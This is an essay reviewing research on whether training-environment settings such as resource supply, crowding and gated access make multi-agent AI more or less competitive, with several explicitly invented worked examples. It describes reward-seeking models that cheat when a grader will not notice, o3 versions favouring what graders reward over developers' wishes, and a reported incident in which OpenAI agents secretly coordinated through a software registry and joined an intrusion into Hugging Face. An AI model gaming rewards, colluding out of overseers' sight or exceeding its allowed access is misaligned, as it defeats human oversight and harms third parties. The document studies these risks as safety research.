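A group can also keep up a behaviour after the agents that introduced it have gone. Some Red-Black teams with three trained agents reached 100% cooperation. When Hsing and colleagues replaced those three with untrained copies, leaving no trained agents on the team, cooperation fell only to 82.5%. Teams that had never included a trained agent cooperated in 24.8% of rounds. The untrained agents could still see how the previous round had gone, and a record of cooperation may have been enough to keep it going.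 Starting a fresh game without that record would test this.

Bad experiences may leave a similar record. In a Sugarscape population of untrained agents with neutral prompts, each agent wrote down its beliefs and revised them after every encounter. Agents that completed five trades or fewer raised their rating of self-interest by an average of 1.32 points on a five-point scale, while those that completed more than 20 left it unchanged. Failed trades may have made agents more selfish, or agents that were becoming selfish may have driven partners away. Either way, the change is in the agent's notes, not in the model, so a designer could undo it by deleting the notes.

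### Partners of many kinds

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) got selfish learners to cooperate by changing their partners rather than their rewards. The agents are small sequence models, which predict what comes next from everything that has happened so far. They are not language models, and they play only a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma.

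Each agent spends half its games with another learner and half with a simple player that never learns. The simple player follows five random probabilities, one for cooperating in the opening round and one for cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. These players can therefore range from one that always cooperates after a defection to one that always retaliates. The agent has to work out from the moves what sort of partner it has.

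Agents trained in this mixture learned to cooperate with each other, although each was rewarded only for its own points. When the researchers removed the simple players, the agents ended up defecting against each other. They also did so when the simple players stayed but each agent knew from the start who its partner was.

The proposed explanation is that facing many kinds of partner teaches an agent to adjust its play during a game, which also makes it possible to manipulate. A partner can respond to the agent's moves so that the agent does best by cooperating, while the partner keeps the larger share. Game theorists call this extortion. When Weis and colleagues froze an agent that had learned to adjust and trained new agents against it, the new agents learned to extort it. When two of these new agents then trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. An agent that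 already knows its partner has less need to respond to the partner's moves, so the partner has less to manipulate.

The extortioners' competitive policy did not outlast the partner that taught it. Some of the shift towards cooperation appeared within single games, before any further learning, and continued training increased it. Their policy was therefore closer to a rule that depended on the partner's behaviour than to a fixed habit. This does not show whether an agent would respond the same way to a change in the supply of resources.

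Training with a larger set of partners doesn't always help. In the HarvestPatch orchard, McKee and colleagues found that agents trained in populations of eight earned no more than agents trained only with copies of themselves. But those partners were all learners with the same kind of reward, while some of the simple players used by Weis's group followed strategies that no selfish learner would settle on.

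### When variety favours reward-seeking

Varying the environments might stop an agent from learning a fixed habit of attack, but the agent could learn a more general strategy instead. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

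Suppose a model plays 1,000 training games, and each game in which a strategy succeeds multiplies that strategy's weight by 1.02. Attacking a rival succeeds in only one environment, an orchard. A general strategy of working out what earns reward and doing it succeeds in every environment, but starts with a millionth of the weight. If all 1,000 games take place in the orchard, both strategies grow equally and the attacking habit keeps its million-to-one lead. If the games are spread evenly over 100 environments, including the orchard, the habit succeeds in only ten games and its weight grows by about a fifth. The general strategy succeeds in all 1,000 games, so its weight grows by a factor of about 400 million and overtakes the habit's.

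*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with another toy model. The less likely a model is to reason about reward at the start of training, the more varied the training must be before that reasoning takes over. The relationship is roughly a power law.

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, defines a reward-seeker as a model that reasons about what would earn high reward and acts on that. Such a model can still behave well. His example is a model that could cheat on a programming test but does the work properly because it expects the grader to notice cheating. In the orchard, a reward-seeker would leave its neighbours alone when apples were plentiful and attack when it expected attacking to earn more reward, as in the last row of the earlier table. A designer who saw it only when apples were plentiful might think that varied training had made it peaceful.

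This also casts doubt on whether the cooperation in Weis's experiment would last. Those agents were selfish throughout, and they cooperated because their partners made it rewarding.

Evidence that real training produces reward-seekers is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of o3 from different stages of training that their grader would reward one thing while their users or developers wanted another, and later versions more often chose what the grader would reward. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. This suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't have this effect on every model, though one failure on a different model doesn't refute the original result.

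### Unlearning a habit

In the cases so far, the agent has mostly stopped learning before the move. If it keeps learning in the rich orchard, the Price equation gives an idea of how fast a habit of attacking would fade. Suppose the agent attacks in half its games, and each update multiplies the probability of attacking games by 0.9 and of peaceful ones by 1.1. The share of attacks falls from 50% to 45% in one update. If the agent attacks in 99% of its games and the gap between the two multipliers is the same, the share falls only to 98.8%, because there are hardly any peaceful games to reinforce.

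A nearly universal habit can take a long time to change, even when it harms the agents that have it. If attacking neither helps nor harms the attacker, selection doesn't act on it, and it may persist indefinitely.

Soubki and colleagues tracked something comparable inside a language model learning to solve school mathematics problems. An internal feature that was correlated with correct answers at the start became stronger, and one correlated with wrong answers became weaker. Both changes levelled off early, while accuracy kept improving. The researchers didn't then reverse the rewards, so the experiment shows how training can select a trait but not how long it takes to remove one.

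### Supply is still missing

None of these studies trains otherwise identical agents under different levels of supply and then swaps their environments. Piche and colleagues changed what the agents learned from, Hsing and colleagues changed the game, and Weis and colleagues changed the partners. The evolved foragers ate more readily when food was short, which shows that agents can acquire a rule that depends on supply. But they all came from the same population, so there was no group raised with plentiful food to compare them with.

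McKee's experiment comes closest, because its maps varied in how densely the apples grew. In one test, the researchers placed a single agent among five from a different training run. Agents trained on one map and placed in a group trained on 10,000 earned the highest rewards, while agents trained on 10,000 maps and placed in a group trained on one earned the lowest. The pattern held on maps that none of the agents had seen.

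That pattern resembles what happens when an exploiter joins cooperators and when a cooperator joins exploiters. Agents trained on one map may have learned to grab apples or tag their neighbours, and kept doing so on new maps. But the study reports rewards, not how often agents tagged each other or stripped a patch. It also compared training on one map with training on many, not poor maps with rich ones, and the maps differed in layout as well as apple density. A crossed test of supply would have to keep the layout and number of maps the same, and count the attacks.

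## Environment design as a way to make AI safer

Anyone who trains agents together has to decide how much they share, how many of them share it, and how easily one can shut out the others. Environment design means making these decisions so that the agents end up less inclined to attack, hoard or exclude. The argument that this would make AI systems safer has four premises:

1. The settings of a training environment change how competitive agents become.
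2. The change lasts after training, including in environments the agents have never met.
3. Designers can choose gentler settings without giving up abilities they need.
4. The gentler settings don't create a worse problem than the one they remove.

The argument needs all four. Without the second, a designer could only change conditions where the agents work, which the designer may not control.

### Shaping goals through the environment

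Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, made an early case for the idea in *Shaping safer goals*, a series of posts from 2020. He thought developers might build very general AI by letting many agents interact in a rich simulated world. Agents that earn reward only for gathering virtual food might learn to communicate or form coalitions, because those skills bring in more food. Overseers would struggle to label individual actions as good or bad, since the tasks don't correspond to anything people want done. Designers could instead change the structure of the world so that agents with better motives are more successful.

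Ngo takes the evolution of human altruism as his model. Altruism can spread if cooperators meet each other more often than they would by chance. People manage this by recognising relatives, remembering how others behaved and choosing their partners. He suggests that people would have become even more altruistic if they could have read each other's minds.

The most concrete proposal in the series aims to train agents to be obedient. A planner receives detailed instructions for a task too complicated to do alone. A worker earns the same reward as the planner but sees only the planner's short commands, and the instructions can change halfway through. Over many tasks and many planners, a worker that pursues its own aim, such as stockpiling resources, should eventually do worse than one that follows commands. Ngo expected that rewarding agents for each other's gains would be an easier way to get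 cooperation. But he thought such agents might still learn to care about acquiring resources, because resources are also useful for helping others. He described all of these ideas as speculative brainstorming.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) assesses a version of the plan to make AI safer through environment design. An agent might follow human instructions only because it expects to gain more resources by obeying. Agents might also learn to cooperate with each other but not with people, much as people might not cooperate with very different aliens.

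Softmax's *scaling alignment*, a company mission statement from April 2025, describes a plan to train agents in simple multiplayer worlds until small groups learn to share a goal. Each group would then act as a larger agent and learn to align with other groups. After several such rounds, the agents would learn to align with humans. The statement reports no results. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), research on multi-agent systems shows that developers can train AI to cooperate more reliably, but nobody has yet applied these techniques to frontier systems.

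### Seven settings

The experiments described so far suggest what each setting would do. Every gentler choice also has a way of going wrong:

| Setting | Gentler choice | Predicted effect | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | More than the agents can use | Little reason to attack or guard | Agents that reproduce soon use up the surplus |
| Regrowth | Stripped patches recover | Overharvesting does less damage | Agents never learn restraint |
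| Numbers | Fewer agents, same supply per head | Less blocking, and each agent bears more of the damage it does | An attacker shares the gain from removing a rival with fewer others |
| Access points | More entrances | Harder to shut others out, more equal harvests | No agent has an owner's reason to save |
| Payoff from removing a rival | Shorter removals, or attacks that use up resources | Fewer attacks | Stocks may run out if attacks were keeping harvesters away |
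| Shared reward | Credit for other agents' gains | More restraint and help | Selfish partners exploit the agents |
| Mix of conditions | Varied supplies and partners | Fewer fixed habits | May favour general reward-seeking |

Increasing the supply of a resource helps only if there is then enough of it. In the invented Gathering example, raising the supply from 0.02 to 0.2 apples per step would have made the gain from each attack ten times as large.

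Shorter removals are more dependable. If a removal lasts no longer than the ten steps an attacker spends aiming, the attacker gains nothing at any level of supply. Removal length would therefore be the first setting to change when training agents in a game like Gathering, although agents trained this way would not have learned to hold back when removing a rival benefits them.

These predictions may depend on how the agents learn. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, trained small neural networks to choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. The environment rewarded one choice or the other, at frequencies that varied by situation. Networks that learned to predict the rewarded choice, and kept rehearsing everything they had seen, ended up matching those frequencies in their own choices. Networks that learned by repeating their own rewarded actions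 moved towards always making whichever choice was rewarded more often.

Suppose attacking is the better choice in 60% of encounters and a designer cuts that to 40%. Agents that match their attack rate to this percentage would attack a third less often, while agents that always pick the action that is usually better would go from always attacking to never attacking. A further cut to 20% would halve the matching agents' remaining attacks but wouldn't change the other agents' behavior. The same change to an environment could therefore have a large effect on agents trained with one method and none on agents trained with another.

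This means designers can't take the size of an effect from someone else's experiment and would have to measure it with their own training method, but it doesn't refute the premise that settings matter. The direction of an effect may be more reliable, since Piche and colleagues' Qwen, Llama and Gemma models all became greedy when each player learned from its own reward.

### Losing the lesson in later training

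Developers usually train a model in several rounds, and a later round may reward only finished tasks. Agents that learned restraint in a well-designed orchard environment could then lose it before anyone uses them.

Brennan and colleagues worked out how fast this would happen to an idealised learner that keeps count of its experience. Suppose the environment has rewarded the rule of conduct h times in some situation and never the task. The learner then goes through n rounds in the same situation that reward only the task. With no initial preference either way, its chance of breaking the rule is:

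(1 + n) / (2 + h + n)

If h is 100, the chance starts at 1%, rises to 10% after ten task-only rounds and reaches 50% after 100. A first violation comes much sooner than that:

| Times the environment rewarded the rule | Task-only rounds until the learner breaks it half the time | Task-only rounds until a first violation is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |

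Training a hundred times longer delays the first violation only about ninefold. Companies also run many copies of a model at once. With 100 copies of the learner in the bottom row, at least one is more likely than not to commit a violation within about four rounds.

A learner that forgets earlier rewards does worse. If each new reward moves its behaviour a tenth of the way towards the rewarded choice, seven rounds that reward only the task will reverse that behaviour, no matter how long the learner had followed the rule.

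The small networks showed the same difference. After about 21 task-only rounds per situation, the prediction network that kept training on its whole history broke the rule 12% of the time. The prediction networks that trained only on the newest example broke it more than 97% of the time after three or four rounds.

A designer can therefore argue that later training needn't erase what a model learned in an earlier environment, provided that developers keep mixing that environment into the new training. This condition may not hold when a customer adapts the model, because the customer may not have the old environment or any reason to pay for it. The evidence also doesn't concern scarcity, and it comes from networks that took two numbers as input and made one choice, in an environment that rewarded good conduct directly.

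Cooperation learned in training must also carry over to new environments. Hsing and colleagues' cooperative training carried over from a voting game to Sugarscape, but Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues describe groups with deliberately aligned incentives as generally brittle in unfamiliar situations. Harmful habits may also carry over. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) warns that agents can learn aggressive trial and error in simulations where mistakes have no consequences, then keep doing it in real systems where some mistakes are irreversible.

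If one attack would be a disaster, the designer should make it impossible rather than just unlikely. Over 139 encounters in which breaking the rule is never right, Brennan and colleagues' learner breaks it 4.5 times on average if it starts with no preference, and 0.014 times if it starts with a very strong bias towards the rule. Only a hard prohibition brings this to zero, but if the prohibition is a mistake, the agent can't learn to act differently. Agents in Perolat's orchard emptied it sooner when they had no beam, though banning the beam would have looked like an obvious safety measure.

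### Abilities that come from competing

Competition can teach agents things their designers didn't know how to teach. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2018) point out in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* that agents competing against copies of themselves can develop behaviour far more complex than their environment. Their opponents improve as they do, so the difficulty stays about right. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues note that a beginner that trained only against a grandmaster would never win and so would have no reward to learn from. In Leibo's Malthusian training, crowding drove agents to discover food that solitary learners missed.

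A designer who removes all rivalry may therefore end up with harmless agents that can't do much. But agents can compete without fighting over a shared supply, as two chess programs do when they improve by playing each other. A designer could keep contests of skill and remove the features that reward agents for driving each other out or taking what others need.

Ngo also proposed keeping the benefits by starting training in competitive worlds and moving the agents to safer ones once they are capable. He thought the safer worlds might be difficult mainly for beginners. The risk is that the agents keep their competitive motives, and Brennan and colleagues' experiments in the reverse order give some reason to worry. Their prediction network with rehearsal of its whole history trained for about 14 task-only rounds in each situation, then about 139 in which the environment also rewarded conduct.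 It still broke the rule about 10% of the time, while the version without rehearsal fell below 10% almost immediately. A good memory preserves whatever came first, so a developer using Ngo's sequence would want the agents to remember their skills but forget their competitive motives, and nobody knows how to do that reliably.

Deployed agents share limited processors, token quotas and money. An agent that had unlimited tokens throughout training had no reason to conserve them, and may use up its whole quota halfway through a job.

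Such an agent does need to experience scarcity, but it doesn't need to compete with other agents for the same supply. Suppose four agents each need about 600 tokens for a task, and only 2,000 are available. If they draw on a common pool, an agent gains by taking 600 before the others do. If each has a private allowance of 500, the supply per agent is the same, but an agent can finish only by using fewer tokens. Private allowances would teach agents to use tokens sparingly without teaching them to take from each other. They waste tokens when one agent has some left over and another runs out, so an operator may still prefer a pool, and agents trained only with private allowances would be unprepared for it.

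### Peaceful agents with aggressive neighbours

Agents trained with plentiful resources may be easy to exploit when resources become scarce. Greedy partners exploited Piche's language models in a similar way after those models had been trained to maximize the pair's total reward.

Peaceful agents can also make aggression more rewarding for others. In the invented Gathering example with 0.1 apples per step, an attacker collected 91 apples against a peaceful agent but only 45 against another attacker. If companies choose agents by how much they collect, the first company to deploy peaceful agents roughly doubles the harvest of its rival's aggressive ones. Making one company's agents safer could then increase aggression overall.

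Agents can cooperate without being easy to exploit, though. Piche's agents trained with Advantage Alignment lost much less to greedy partners and still did well with each other. A training environment could include exploiters and occasional shortages, so that agents learn to stop giving when a partner keeps taking. Some agents may learn to strike first in this harsher environment, but it still seems better than training them only with plentiful resources, because most deployed agents will eventually meet other people's agents.

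### Peace through exclusion

A peaceful orchard can be unfair. In an orchard with six agents and thirty apples behind a gate, one agent might control the gate, take 25 apples and let the other five have one each. The five have learned that trying to get more only wastes their time, so none of them attacks. On Perolat and colleagues' measures, this orchard gets the maximum score for peace but only 0.33 for equality. A designer who selected training environments for low attack rates would prefer it to an orchard where agents occasionally fight and everyone gets five apples.

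Measuring equality and access along with peace helps, but equal harvests are not conclusive if the agents have different needs. A more direct test is to open a second entrance without further training. If the other five agents rush in, they had been staying away because of the guard.

Agents may also exclude outsiders who don't appear in the measurements. Miletitch's aggressive robots tolerated their nestmates but drove others away, and Hubinger worries that AI agents could treat people as the outsiders. Brennan and colleagues describe a real case in which agents cooperated to do harm. In the summer of 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, each meant to work in isolation on a cybersecurity task, turned a software registry into a shared message board. About 700 then took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators found that some agents had helped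 others without benefiting themselves.

Nobody has established how those agents acquired their behaviour, so the case isn't evidence that cooperative training caused it. It does show that more cooperation among agents isn't always safer for everyone else. Designers could make losses to people, or to convincing stand-ins for them, count in training. Agents trained this way still might not care about real people, which is the same generalisation problem with higher stakes. I think this is the weakest point in the argument's fourth premise.

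### A learned rule for sharing a pool

A designer who can't rely on training can change how resources are divided in the environment where the agents work. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, trained an AI system to do this for groups of people.

Four players shared a pool of 200 units. In each round, a manager gave every player some units, and each player decided how many to return and how many to keep as earnings. Returned units grew by 40%, but the pool could never hold more than 200 and could not recover from zero. If the manager divided the whole pool equally and everyone returned about 71%, the pool refilled completely and each player kept about 14 units that round, while a player who returned nothing kept 50.

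The simplest managers followed a fixed formula. If R is the size of the pool and cᵢ is what player i returned in the last round, player i receives:

eᵢ = w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × cᵢ / Σc

When w is 1, every player receives the same amount, so free riders lose nothing by keeping all their units. When w is 0, players receive units in proportion to what they returned. Anyone who returns nothing therefore receives nothing next time, has nothing to return, and is permanently excluded.

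To train a better manager, Koster and colleagues first recorded several hundred games between people and trained neural networks to imitate the players. A reinforcement-learning system then played manager to these virtual players, with their total earnings as its reward. Finally, 160 groups of real people played 40 rounds each, with 40 groups under each manager:

| Manager | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Games that lasted with all four players still receiving units |
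|---|---|---|
| Equal shares (w = 1) | 5% | 5% |
| Mixed (w = 0.5) | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional shares (w = 0) | 60% | 0% |
| Learned | 65% | 55% |

The final 55% is probably a share of all 40 games, since 55% of 40 is exactly 22. The paper's wording suggests a share of the 26 games that lasted, but 55% of 26 isn't a whole number. Players earned about 150% more under the learned manager than under proportional shares, the best of the fixed formulas. Their earnings were also more equal, with a Gini coefficient of just over 0.2 instead of just under 0.4.

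The learned manager shared the pool more equally when it was full and, when it was low, favoured players who returned more. When players returned nothing, it usually excluded them for only one to five rounds, then brought them back with a generous offer.

Koster and colleagues turned this pattern into a rule simple enough to explain to players, by letting w depend on the pool: w = (R/200)²². The high exponent makes the rule almost proportional until the pool is nearly full. This is what it offers a player who returned nothing in the last round:

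| Units in the pool | w | Offer to that player |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 50 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 15 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 4.4 |
| 150 | 0.002 | 0.07 |

Players could return only whole units, so an offer of 0.07 kept a player out. In simulations, the rule worked best when the pool recovered before excluded players rejoined, because those players then received enough to contribute again.

In a second experiment, players earned similar amounts under the simple rule and the learned manager, but their earnings were more equal under the simple rule. A retrained manager later produced higher total earnings than the rule, but not more equal ones. Players clearly preferred the simple rule and judged it fairer. However, they had read an explanation of how the rule worked and were told only the learned manager's goal, so the explanation may account for some of their preference.

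In a last experiment, 80 groups played three games in a row, under either the retrained manager or proportional shares. Earnings rose from the first game to the third under the retrained manager and fell under proportional shares, so the manager's advantage didn't depend on players being new to it.

The earlier *Designing Human Centered AI Mechanisms* (2022) trained a system to win players' votes in an investment game that had no resource pool they could deplete. The system learned to redistribute the proceeds in a way that reduced initial inequality and penalised free riders, and a majority preferred it to a human design.

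Changing one formula was enough to change how groups behaved, which is encouraging for anyone who has to divide a pool of tokens among AI agents. The results don't transfer directly, though, because the manager learned from imitations of people in Britain and the United States, and AI agents might respond differently. Tokens also don't grow when an agent returns them, so an operator would have to reward something else, such as finished work, and agents would have a reason to exaggerate it. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues observe that, in collectives generally, more intelligent members are more useful but harder to control through what they experience.

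### Eight orchards and a ninth

Testing whether training environments matter requires changing one thing at a time. Suppose researchers build orchards for six agents that differ in three ways:

- **Supply.** Each agent could pick ten apples a day. The orchard grows either four per agent or twelve.
- **Crowding.** The same trees stand either on a large map or on one with most of the empty ground removed. Supply per head stays the same.
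- **Excludability.** The trees are either in the open or behind a wall with one gate.

Two levels of each factor give eight orchards. Shrinking the map is a better way to increase crowding than adding agents, because a larger group would also spread the gain from removing a rival among more agents. But a smaller map shortens the walk between trees, so the researchers should also train a lone agent on each map to measure that effect.

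They then train one population in each of the eight orchards, stop all learning, and test every population in all eight, which gives 64 results. They also test each population in a ninth orchard that none of them has seen, with a new layout, berries instead of apples and a moderate supply. This adds eight results, for a total of 72.

Averaging over crowding and excludability reduces the 64 results to four numbers for supply, each the mean of 16 results. The training effect is the average for populations raised in scarcity minus the average for those raised in plenty. The situation effect is the average in scarce test orchards minus the average in plentiful ones. Here are three invented outcomes, in attacks per 1,000 steps:

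| What the agents learned | Raised in plenty, tested in plenty | Raised in plenty, tested in scarcity | Raised in scarcity, tested in plenty | Raised in scarcity, tested in scarcity | Training effect | Situation effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed habit | 5 | 5 | 45 | 45 | 40 | 0 |
| Response to current supply only | 5 | 45 | 5 | 45 | 0 | 40 |
| Rule for shortages, learned in scarcity | 5 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 20 | 20 |

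In the last row, training in scarcity and facing a shortage each appear to add 20 attacks on average, but neither adds any without the other. The researchers should therefore compare how much each group's attacks increase in a shortage, as well as the two averages. Populations trained in scarcity make 40 more attacks when apples run short, while those trained in plenty don't attack any more often.

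The same calculation works for crowding and excludability. It can also show whether the settings interact, for example if agents become aggressive only after training with both a shortage and a gate.

Eight of the 64 results come from populations in their own orchards, where they know every path. A population might look calm elsewhere just because it is lost. The ninth orchard helps here because it is new to all of them, and any difference between the eight populations there must come from their training or from chance. The results might look like this (again invented):

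| Training orchard | Open | One gate |
|---|---|---|
| Plentiful, large map | 4 | 6 |
| Plentiful, small map | 8 | 10 |
| Scarce, large map | 14 | 20 |
| Scarce, small map | 18 | 24 |

Populations trained in scarcity average 19 attacks and those trained in plenty average 7, so scarcity in training adds 12. A small map and a gate each add 4 on average, but the gate adds 6 after training in scarcity and only 2 after training in plenty. With these numbers, a designer who could change only one thing should raise the supply of resources during training.

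Each orchard would need more than one population, because training runs vary by chance. Two of Piche's eight Advantage Alignment runs produced greedy agents, although all eight used the same method. With ten runs per orchard, the researchers would have 80 populations and 720 results, and could check whether a difference of 12 attacks is larger than the usual variation between runs.

The attack counts help show whether settings matter and whether their effects carry over to new places. To test the rest of the argument, the researchers could record each population's harvest and how equally it is shared, place single agents among exploiters, and repeat the 72 tests after a round of training that rewards only picking apples. If the populations still differed in the ninth orchard after this training, designers would have good reason to choose training environments carefully. If the populations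 had all become alike, designers would do better to focus on supply, access and allocation rules where the agents work.
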